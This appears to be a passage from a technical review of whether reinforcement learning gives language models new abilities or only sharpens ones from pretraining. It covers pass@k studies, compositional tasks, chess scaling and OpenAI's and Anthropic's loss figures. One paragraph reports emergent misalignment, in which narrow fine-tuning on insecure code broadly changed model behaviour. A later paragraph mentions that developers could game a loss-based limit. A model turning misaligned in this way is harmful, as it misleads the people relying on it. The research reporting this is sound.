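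The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base model and the fine-tuned model on the new task, which developers can measure without testing every older skill. Shenfeld and colleagues studied the link in a small network that first learned to recognise clothes and handwritten digits. The new task was to show whether a digit was even or odd by answering with any digit of the same kind, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers for a 4. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how well the networks still recognised clothes, regardless of the training method. For the language models, it accounted for 71%.

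The example of the walkers at the fork shows why learning from one's own attempts leads to a nearby solution. At first, 50% go left, 30% go right and 20% stay. The new task rewards any movement, so each of the following policies succeeds every time.

| Policy after training | Left / right / stay | KL divergence from the start, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own successes in proportion | 62.5 / 37.5 / 0 | 0.32 |
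| Drifts to its most common success | 100 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 |
| Copies a teacher who always goes right | 0 / 100 / 0 | 1.74 |

(These figures measure the divergence from the new policy to the old one. The experiments used the opposite direction, which would be infinite here because none of the new policies ever stays.)

RL can reinforce only what the model already does, so it raises the probability of successes that were already fairly likely. The first policy is the closest one to the start that always succeeds. The second, which simple policy gradients approach in the long run, is also closer to the start than the teacher's policy is. RL can thus reduce the variety of answers to the trained request while leaving the model near its starting point. A teacher can demonstrate solutions that the student rarely produces. If the teacher always jumped the fence, which the walkers do once in a million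 attempts, its policy would be about 20 bits from the start. RL's bias toward nearby policies protects older skills, but it also makes distant solutions hard to find.

Two further experiments suggest that the distribution of training answers matters more than the kind of training. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which set of correct labels was closest to the original model's outputs. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model caused about as much forgetting as RL. A version of RL that learned only from its successes also stayed close to the original model. This counts against other researchers' explanation that RL's advantage comes from using failed attempts to push the model away from wrong answers.

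These results come from small models and fairly short training runs. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the divergence on one task predicts losses on others. RL also has no fixed limit on how far it can move a model, and the long runs behind the reasoning models of 2026 may move one much further than these did.

### Transfer to untrained tasks

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Chu and colleagues, tested whether models could apply a new skill more widely, which is different from keeping old ones. It used an arithmetic card game and a visual navigation task, and changed the rules or the appearance of the images after training. Models trained with RL handled both kinds of change, while models trained with SFT tended to apply the rules they had memorised. RL also improved the models' ability to recognise what was in the images. But the RL models had all gone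 through SFT first, and Chu and colleagues found that they needed it to produce answers in a stable format. The result therefore supports adding RL after SFT, but is little evidence on whether SFT can be skipped.

Mathematics is an important test case because developers use it heavily in RL. Huan and colleagues (2025), cited by Shenfeld and colleagues, found that RL on mathematics carried over to related tasks better than SFT did. This fits the evidence on forgetting, since a model that stays close to its starting point keeps more of the abilities a new task might need.

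Part of the gap again comes from the data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT examples. It also notes that SFT on a stronger model's solutions can match or outperform RL in some settings, particularly for small models. Comparisons of SFT with RL usually change both the objective and the source of the answers. When researchers have changed only the source, as in the digit experiments, SFT has sometimes matched or outperformed RL.

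A fine-tuned model may keep its older skills yet behave quite differently, a change that a general knowledge score would miss. In the insecure-code experiments, supervised training on narrow data caused a broad change in behavior, which researchers call emergent misalignment, so such a shift can occur without any reward. The shift did not appear when the training prompts asked for insecure code. This fits the idea that distance from the starting model matters, because a model that gives people what they ask for would already write insecure code on request, but would seldom do so unprompted.

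## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the pretrained model lacked

RL often leaves a model close to where it started, which protects its older skills but raises doubt about whether RL can add new ones. A test score can rise because the model has learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or because it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. In the second case, the ability came from pretraining. Researchers try to tell the two cases apart by giving a model many attempts at each problem.

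### Success over many attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Researchers don't know p, so they make n attempts and count the c correct ones. Simply replacing p with c/n gives an estimate that is too low on average. The standard estimator, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2021 to test models that write code, is

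1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. Suppose a model gets two of ten attempts right and we want pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them include only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Treating c/n = 0.2 as the chance of success on each attempt would instead give 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, or 67%.

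Suppose a base model solves each of ten test problems with probability 0.05. After RL, it solves six of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other four.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@18 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 40% | 60% | 99% |
| After RL | 54% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The base model matches the trained model at about 18 attempts and does much better with more. RL has made six problems easy and left the model unable to solve four that it could solve before, but pass@1 alone would show a tenfold improvement. If the trained model's curve instead stayed above the base model's at every practical number of attempts, that would be evidence of new ability.

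### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models led their starting models when allowed few attempts per problem but fell behind when allowed many. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion with versions that had gone straight from pretraining to RL, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The base models overtook the RL versions on all six mathematics tests as attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one test, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The programming and visual reasoning tests gave similar curves, although the starting models there had already been fine-tuned.

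They also followed Qwen2.5-7B through training. The table gives its scores, in percent, on 821 competition-style problems that it had not trained on.

| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had hardly changed. Most of the loss in coverage came later, when accuracy on new problems rose little. Accuracy on the training set, which had only 2,000 problems, kept rising to 42.5%, so the model may have partly memorised those problems in the later steps. In a comparison of six RL algorithms on the same 821 problems, three finished slightly above the base model at 256 attempts and three below it. These results are better evidence that ordinary RL adds little coverage than that it always reduces coverage.

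A KL penalty didn't help. When Yue and colleagues added a weak one, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell a long way.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on what its RL-trained version can do. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the RL version solved 19, all of them among the 23. To check whether the RL version's solutions were unusual for the base model, they also measured the solutions' perplexity, a per-token average of how unpredictable a text is under the base model. On two AIME problems, it was about the same as for the more predictable of the base model's own solutions. But this average can hide a decisive step. In a 1,000-token solution, a single step to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by only 1.4%.

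Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did increase coverage. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, had clearly higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

A later report of a crossing in a newer model is much weaker evidence. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with the same model after 200 steps of RL. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, or from 20 to 19 of the 30 test problems. Chance could easily account for one lost problem, since a model that solves a problem once in 64 attempts on average will miss it in all 64 more than a third of the time. It is a little more informative that the RL-trained model solved none of the ten problems the base model missed. Verma took the result as a reason to cancel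 a longer run, but noted that recipes designed for prolonged RL might behave differently.

### What pass@k can miss

With enough attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind rare successes. On a school mathematics test, there were 25 problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts at each, and it had at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The RL version also had 25 such problems, 23 with a sound solution. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any working. Of the hardest that remained, the base model had a sound solution to five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case, and the RL version to four out of six. Luck therefore inflates both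 curves a little, but these checks, which cover few problems, give no sign that it inflates the base model's more. Guessing is very unlikely to work in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

Sampling settings can also make an unlikely answer impossible. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the likeliest tokens that together reach 95% of the probability. Suppose a solution can start in two ways and the base model splits 80/20 between them. If temperature is applied before top-p, as is usual, it changes the split to 91/9, and top-p keeps both ways. If RL moves the original split to 90/10, the temperature changes that to 97.5/2.5, and top-p removes the second way. The trained model will then never produce it, although its policy still gives it 10%. Yue and colleagues tested for part of this effect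 by raising the RL version's temperature until its output had the same entropy as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but was still lower than the base model's.

The comparison is also least precise at the largest k on each curve, where it matters most. Yue and colleagues set n equal to that k, so the estimator can only return 0 or 1 for each problem, depending on whether any attempt succeeded. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will usually score 0 at k = 100, just like a model that can't solve it. In the example with ten problems, if the tuned model had a 0.1% success rate on the last four, its pass@100 would rise only from 60% to 64%, but its pass@5,000 would be over 99%.

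A deeper disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct proof, so a base model's success is meaningful only at a realistic number of attempts, k. There is no natural cutoff for k. One success in 1,024 attempts is useful if a program can recognise it, but almost useless to a person asking for medical advice. For an agent that gets one chance to act, a rise in success rate from 1% to 90% is, for practical purposes, a new ability. Pass@k at large k tests only whether the trained model could have achieved its results by selecting from what the base model already produced.

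### Longer training and unfamiliar puzzles

Much of the evidence for crossings comes from fairly short training on mathematics and programming, which pretraining data covers well. ProRL, a 2025 method whose developers included researchers at NVIDIA, is the best-known attempt to train for much longer and on more varied tasks. It uses a model with 1.5 billion parameters and takes several measures to keep the model's choices from narrowing. One is to periodically replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model, which lets the policy move further. If every phase reached its optimum, then by the formula for that optimum, ten phases at β = 1 would produce the same policy as one phase at β = 0.1. For the walkers at the fork, that would raise the probability of going left from 59% to 82%.

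Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, summarise ProRL as having discovered strategies that the starting model didn't produce even with extensive sampling, mainly in areas where that model was weak. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, later retested its models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Of the 3,404 questions they compared, the second version of ProRL's model solved 48 that the starting model never did, and never solved 175 that the starting model had.

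Some of the gains were real. On one graph-colouring task, the first version of the ProRL model still led the starting model at the largest number of attempts tested. On another, it was right on the first attempt 96% of the time, against 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model's score rose from 28% with one attempt to 30% with 1,024, while the starting model's rose from 4% to 40%. On AIME 2024, the ProRL model solved 25 of the 30 problems within 8,192 attempts, and the starting model solved 28.

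The starting model here had already learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with RL. The comparison therefore shows what further RL added to a model already influenced by RL, not to a base model. Larger models gained and lost fewer questions. After the further RL, one with 14 billion parameters could solve 8 questions it couldn't solve before, but could no longer solve 23 others, out of about 2,950.

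Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single set of problems, once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions and once with RL. After SFT, the model solved at least as many problems within 256 attempts as it had before on all six tests. After RL, it solved fewer on four tests and more on the two AIME tests. On Minerva, the RL model solved 41% of problems in one attempt, compared with 36% for the SFT model, but within 256 attempts the SFT model solved 67% and the RL model 55%. The worked solutions contain information that a pass-or-fail reward doesn't, so the two training runs differed in information as well as in objective.

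Cheng and colleagues tested whether the results depend on what pretraining covered. They assembled Guru, a set of 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and reading tables, and used it to train Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. On AIME, the smaller base model caught up with its RL version at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The larger base model did not catch up in the range tested. On zebra puzzles, which involve working out who lives where and owns what from a list of clues, both RL versions stayed ahead of their base models. The smaller RL version stopped improving at around 32 attempts, while the larger one kept improving.

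Cheng and colleagues suggest that zebra puzzles are rarer in pretraining data than mathematics and code, so the base model has less ability for RL to bring out. Their transfer experiments are consistent with this. RL on other subjects improved mathematics, programming and science, perhaps because it brought out skills the model already had. Logic, simulation and tables improved much only when the model trained on them directly. But nobody counted the zebra puzzles in Qwen's training data, and some of the gain may come from learning the answer format. The Guru model scored 39% on these puzzles, while three earlier models trained by RL from the same 7-billion-parameter base scored 1% or less, even though the scoring gave credit for partly correct answers.

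Cheng and colleagues found that raising the temperature or top-p increased pass@k at large k, and they advise caution in treating that score as the limit of a model's reasoning.

### Putting known skills together

A cleaner test is to teach a model separate skills and see whether RL can teach it to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, did this with functions that transform strings. If one function reverses a string and another repeats it, applying them in turn changes "abc" to "cba" and then to "cbacba". Once a model knew the individual functions, RL taught it to work out combinations, including ones it hadn't practised and chains longer than those in its training. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model knew that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

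Later experiments found that models needed more supervised training before RL worked well. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of calculations in which each result feeds the next. RL on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had first seen supervised examples with two parts. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, although the model could do each part separately. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar gap for chains of four string functions. Direct RL stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised training on combinations reached about 40%, and RL then raised this to about 50%. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reuses the 24 string functions from Yuan and colleagues' study, likewise finds that RL improves performance on unseen combinations after supervised training on worked examples.

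The length of the chains may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a model gets each step right 20% of the time when it has to chain them. It would complete a two-step chain in 4% of attempts and a four-step chain in 0.16%. About half of all groups of 16 attempts would contain a success on the two-step chain, but only one group in 40 would on the four-step chain. Yuan and colleagues could start from combinations of two functions, while the experiments in which RL alone failed used at least three parts.

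Whether RL adds abilities also depends on the kind of task. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models by RL on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed on problems that needed two skills at once. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. It trained separately on features such as rotating boxes, moving boxes and gravity. On unseen combinations of these features, its success rate rose from near zero to 60–70%. The paper's explanation is that a programmer can often combine two simulations by merging their code, whereas a mathematical problem that needs two skills may require a new line of reasoning. In both studies, performance stayed near zero on problems that required a different kind of solution.

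*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that RL on tasks combining several skills also improved the individual skills, but RL on individual skills did not reliably improve performance on the combined tasks. It recommends training agents on whole workflows, such as a series of tool calls in which each depends on the previous one, and not only on single calls.

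Pass@k counts successes but doesn't show what kind of solution produced them. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the structure of solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to make a target. They drew each solution as a tree. A calculation such as (a + b) × (c − d) is balanced because it splits into two parts of equal size, while a − (b × (c + d)) nests one calculation inside another on the right. RL-trained models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on, and used tree shapes absent from their training. They mastered the balanced shapes first and remained unreliable on those that nest to the right. The models did more than repeat memorised solutions, since they arranged smaller calculations in new ways, but every part of the new solutions was already familiar.

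RL has gone further than this in board games, where AlphaZero learned to play strongly without any human examples. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the fact that a language model needs pretraining to produce anything worth rewarding, and pretraining also keeps most of its attempts close to what it would have written without RL.

### Adding a teacher

If RL fails on hard problems because the model never produces a correct solution to reinforce, a few demonstrations might be enough to start the learning. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a training method around this idea in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they sampled the model up to 256 times on each training problem to find the limit of its ability. They chose ten problems that it solved only after many attempts and ten that it narrowly failed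 to solve, and fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to those twenty. They then ran ordinary RL on problems of suitable difficulty and measured the limit again.

Across five models and three mathematics tests, the teacher method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while RL alone lowered it by 0.5. Results varied widely between models. For Qwen3-8B, RL alone raised pass@256 by about 14 points and beat the teacher method on two of the three tests. For a Llama model, RL alone lowered it by 15 points and the teacher method raised it by 7.

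The teacher's solutions bring in information from outside the model, so these gains don't show that reward alone gives the model new abilities. The experiment compares the starting model, ordinary RL and the full method. It doesn't include a version that used only the teacher's solutions, so we can't tell how much the RL stage contributed.

Some of the figures also look doubtful. One starting model had learned from a version of DeepSeek-R1, yet it solved no AIME 2024 problem on the first attempt and only 17% within 256 attempts, which is implausibly low for such a model. If the test cut off long answers or misread their format, part of the improvement could come from learning to finish in time. For three of the five models, the reported counts of unsolved problems also disagree with the reported percentages. The result is reasonable evidence that demonstrations and RL can work together, but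 the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Controlling what the model has seen

Most of these studies have the weakness that nobody knows exactly what was in the base model's pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own 100-million-parameter models entirely on artificial word problems. A program generated each problem from a network of quantities linked by arithmetic operations, then wrote it up as a story about animals in a zoo, teachers in a school or films at a festival. The number of operations set the difficulty. An attempt counted as correct only if every required step and the final answer were right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

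Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, the model solved nearly all problems of that length, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. They then used RL to train copies of the model on about 200,000 problems each, drawn from different levels of difficulty.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 as well, by up to 42%, when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve. When the training problems were too easy or had 17 to 20 operations, rewards soon stopped rising.

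The models trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations also improved on problems with 15 to 20, which they had not trained on and had almost never solved before. RL can therefore improve a model on hard problems without the model solving them during training, because a method strengthened on problems it can sometimes solve can also work on harder ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that a model fails on its first attempt but solves within k attempts, and selecting new problems as it improves.

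They also varied how well pretraining prepared the model for RL at this level. When a fifth of the pretraining data came from the upper part of the 2-to-10 range, RL added more than 22 points to pass@128 on the hardest problems. With less of this data, the model had learned too little for RL to build on. With more, the model was already better before RL, so RL added less.

### How little exposure is enough

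In a second set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested whether RL can carry a skill into a new setting. They pretrained models on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, plus varying amounts of school problems with only two operations. They then trained the models with RL on both settings equally, at all levels of difficulty. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, RL failed to teach the model to solve them. When they made up 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and the gains in pass@128 reached 60%.

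One per cent here is 100 million tokens. The experiments don't show whether the share or the amount matters more. If the amount does, a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens would need less than a thousandth of one per cent.

The content of the exposure also matters. In a related experiment, school problems made up only 0.1% of pretraining but covered the full range from 2 to 20 operations. RL on zoo problems alone then substantially improved performance on school problems. When simple school problems made up 1% of pretraining, RL needed school problems in its own data too. It achieved little when they were 1% of that data, but raised pass@128 by more than 76 points when they were about 10%. The 1% figure is therefore not a general threshold, though all the successful runs had some exposure in pretraining.

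Zhang and colleagues checked whether the models were only copying solutions from the zoo setting. On easy school problems, correct solutions mostly had the same structure as familiar zoo problems. On harder ones, more of the structures were new, especially after greater exposure in pretraining. This is the study's clearest sign that the models were composing solutions.

### Dividing a fixed amount of computation

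Midtraining lets a model train on harder problems before RL begins. Zhang and colleagues converted the compute used by RL into an equivalent number of ordinary training tokens to compare different divisions of the same compute budget. RL generates several answers per problem and also trains on them, so 100 steps of RL on about 100,000 problems use as much compute as ordinary training on 2.1 billion tokens.

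Midtraining and RL both used mainly problems with 11 to 14 operations. Spending 80% of the budget on midtraining and 20% on RL gave the best first-attempt accuracy on those problems. The reverse split was best by that measure on the hardest problems, which had 15 to 20 operations. In one comparison, midtraining followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. With budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more, however, RL alone had the highest pass@128 on them. Prediction during midtraining quickly improved the models on problems similar to the training data, and RL became more useful as the problems became less similar.

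Rewarding the individual steps as well as the final answer added another 4% to 5% to first-attempt accuracy on the hardest problems. A model rewarded only for the answer can learn a wrong method that happens to give the right number, and that method is less likely to work on a longer problem.

### How far this reconciles the two camps

Zhang and colleagues argue that the two sides tested different parts of the same range of tasks. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming tests, which resemble much of what base models saw in pretraining, and found that RL only made existing solutions more likely. Yuan and colleagues used artificial tasks that pretraining had barely covered, but whose basic skills the model had learned, and found that RL led it to combine those skills in new ways. Guru's contrast between AIME and zebra puzzles fits this account, as does the failure of direct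 RL on long chains of functions, which were too far beyond what the models could already do.

This account explains why RL often fails to raise pass@k, but it explains less well why pass@k falls. In the controlled study, pass@128 on familiar problems was already close to 100%, so it had little room to rise. Yue and colleagues' base model solved only 69% of the competition-style problems within 256 attempts, so it had plenty of room, yet longer RL still lowered the figure. ProRL's model also lost more questions than it gained, both in mathematics and outside it. Part of that loss must come from RL narrowing the range of solutions the model already has, which training on problems of the right difficulty doesn't by itself prevent. Some newer methods reward a model for pass@k directly.

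The study is also small and simple. Its models had a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens and were trained only on arithmetic stories, in which harder problems are mostly longer. Some problems in mathematics and programming are short but require an unfamiliar idea, and *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe* suggest that RL did little to help the models they tested solve such problems. A study of chess models also controls the pretraining data and tests the question in a richer domain.

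The evidence best supports the view that RL can teach a model to solve problems that its base version would not solve in any practical number of attempts, as long as pretraining or a teacher has supplied the component skills and the model can already solve some of the training problems. This weakens the claim that all of an agent's abilities come from prediction. There is much less support for the idea that reward could also supply the component skills, at least in language models of the sizes these studies tested.

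## How capability gains divide between pretraining and reinforcement learning

If RL mostly builds on skills that pretraining supplied, a developer with a fixed budget must decide how to divide it between the two stages. Shen and colleagues measured this trade-off in their chess models, where they controlled all the training data and could check every move. For the largest language models, the best evidence comes from figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026, which the two companies interpret differently.

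### The best split in chess

The pretraining data for the chess models consisted of 54 billion tokens of fast games that people played on Lichess in 2022. Shen and colleagues used 156,000 puzzles for later training and 1,480 for testing, with no board position appearing in more than one of these datasets. For SFT, they sampled several continuations of each puzzle from a pretrained model, merged those that began with the same moves into a tree, and wrote out the tree branch by branch before the solution. In larger models, this gave a higher pass@16 than SFT on the solutions alone.

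They then ran RL from checkpoints saved at different points in pretraining, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Starting from an earlier checkpoint left more of the total compute for RL but meant starting with a weaker player. For the 20-million-parameter model, the share of compute spent on RL that gave the best pass@1 rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Extra RL couldn't make up for a weak starting player at small budgets, but as budgets grew, further pretraining brought smaller gains and RL became the better use of additional compute.

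Shen and colleagues summarise the results in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

Here R is pass@1 after RL, L is the pretraining loss, C is the RL compute, and C₀ is a reference amount of compute, 10²⁰ operations. The first term is the score at C₀, which is higher for models with lower loss. The second term includes g, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. This gain grows with the number of pretraining tokens T and, more weakly, with the number of parameters N.

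Suppose g is 10 percentage points. Doubling the RL compute then adds 3 points, whether it raises RL's share of the budget from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. The first doubling takes 1% of the budget away from pretraining and the second takes 20%. Doubling RL compute is therefore worthwhile when RL's share is small, but when the share is large, the same compute might add more if used for pretraining.

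Lower pretraining loss strongly predicted a higher score after RL. The rank correlation between loss and score went from −0.93 with little RL to −0.99 with the most, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always came with a higher score. Loss predicted performance less well immediately after SFT. Models with more pretraining also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

Shen and colleagues combine the formula with a standard law for how loss falls during pretraining, and estimate that the best RL share is about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. These percentages are a poor guide to how a frontier developer should split compute between the two stages, because the straight-line relationship holds only while scores are far from their ceiling, and equal numbers of operations can take different amounts of time in each stage.

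The best split of compute between pretraining and RL also depends on how many attempts the user can make. RL raised pass@1 throughout, but in the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 further than spending it on RL.

### How RL changed the choice of moves

A flat pass@16 could mean that RL only sharpened the model's existing preferences, as lowering the sampling temperature does. This kind of sharpening raises every move's probability to the same power and rescales the results to sum to 100%, which keeps the moves in the same order. Squaring, for example, turns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% into 78%, 20% and 2%. Shen and colleagues found that this described the average effect of RL only moderately well, because the best-fitting power varied widely between positions.

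On easy test puzzles, RL mostly strengthened a correct move that was already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured while the correct move stayed outside the top three. Shen and colleagues attribute the weak gains in pass@16 to this mixture of effects.

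The 5% threshold also helps explain why a newly found move may add little to pass@16. A move with a 4% probability already appears in 48% of sets of 16 attempts, so raising it to 40% helps a player who moves once much more than a user who can check 16 answers. The models had never trained on these positions, so RL could not have reinforced these particular moves directly, and the models must have learned something from other puzzles that carried over. This is more than repeating familiar solutions more reliably, but it is far from finding a move that the starting model would almost never play.

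After RL, the models also wrote out better lines of play. They considered more and better candidate moves but didn't look further ahead, and lines of more than five moves remained difficult.

Shen and colleagues tested the pattern outside chess by pretraining a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, most of them from mathematical web pages. They took 14 checkpoints from 10 billion tokens onwards and gave each the same SFT and then RL on about 25,000 problems. Checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster. However, all the checkpoints came from one run of one model, and loss fell as the number of tokens rose. Unlike the chess experiments, this one therefore can't separate the effect of loss from the effect of token count.

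### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pachocki similarly argues that if frontier models' intelligence comes mostly from training a predictor, progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. OpenAI therefore published its base models' log-perplexity on code held out of their training data. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) puts GPT-4 at about 0.91 and reports that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

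Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that these figures use natural logarithms. A model with a loss of 0.99 gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 37%, and one with a loss of 0.76 gives it 47%. Over 1,000 tokens, the difference in loss adds up to 230 units of log-probability, so the better model assigns a typical file of that length a probability about 10¹⁰⁰ times as high.

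The record can also be read as evidence for RL. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

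The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a loss of 0.904 per new token would equal 0.859 per old token, and pretraining would have improved noticeably over those years. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small.

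Raschka thinks the record suggests that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training compute. The published chart plots it against time, so it doesn't show how much compute OpenAI needed for each improvement or used for RL.

### Kaplan's reply

Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the publication and shared Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but it leaves out whatever RL adds. The clearest examples are OpenAI's models, which Kaplan compared using Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures.

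| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 15.5 and 22 points above GPT-4o at almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below o1 and o3. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) notes that a limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

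The table also supports Pachocki's emphasis on prediction. GPT-4.5 doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers, yet it scored 10 points above GPT-4o with a loss only 0.028 lower. In the chess formula, o1 would have the same first term as GPT-4o but differ in RL compute, while GPT-4.5 would differ from GPT-4o mainly in the first term. Both differences raise the score. Pachocki and Kaplan agree on most of the facts but disagree about which part a limit should track.

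However, RL may not account for the whole gap between GPT-4o and o1. The later models also write much more before answering, and OpenAI says that written reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity. The models learned through RL to use the extra text well, so the effect of RL is hard to separate from that of the extra computation at inference. Other changes to the training data could also have helped.

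Kaplan also objects that developers under a limit on loss could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, or put more effort into RL, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the absolute figures aren't comparable between companies.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the top scores did (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Roughly half of these models' recent progress therefore came without any improvement in prediction. RL accounts for only part of that half, which also includes gains from better SFT, longer reasoning and possibly learning from a stronger model's answers. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models.

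### METR's analysis and the timing of the gains

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has recently fallen much faster than before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to data from 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. A fall from 0.904 to 0.76 would take six and a half years at the earlier rate and eleven months at the later one.

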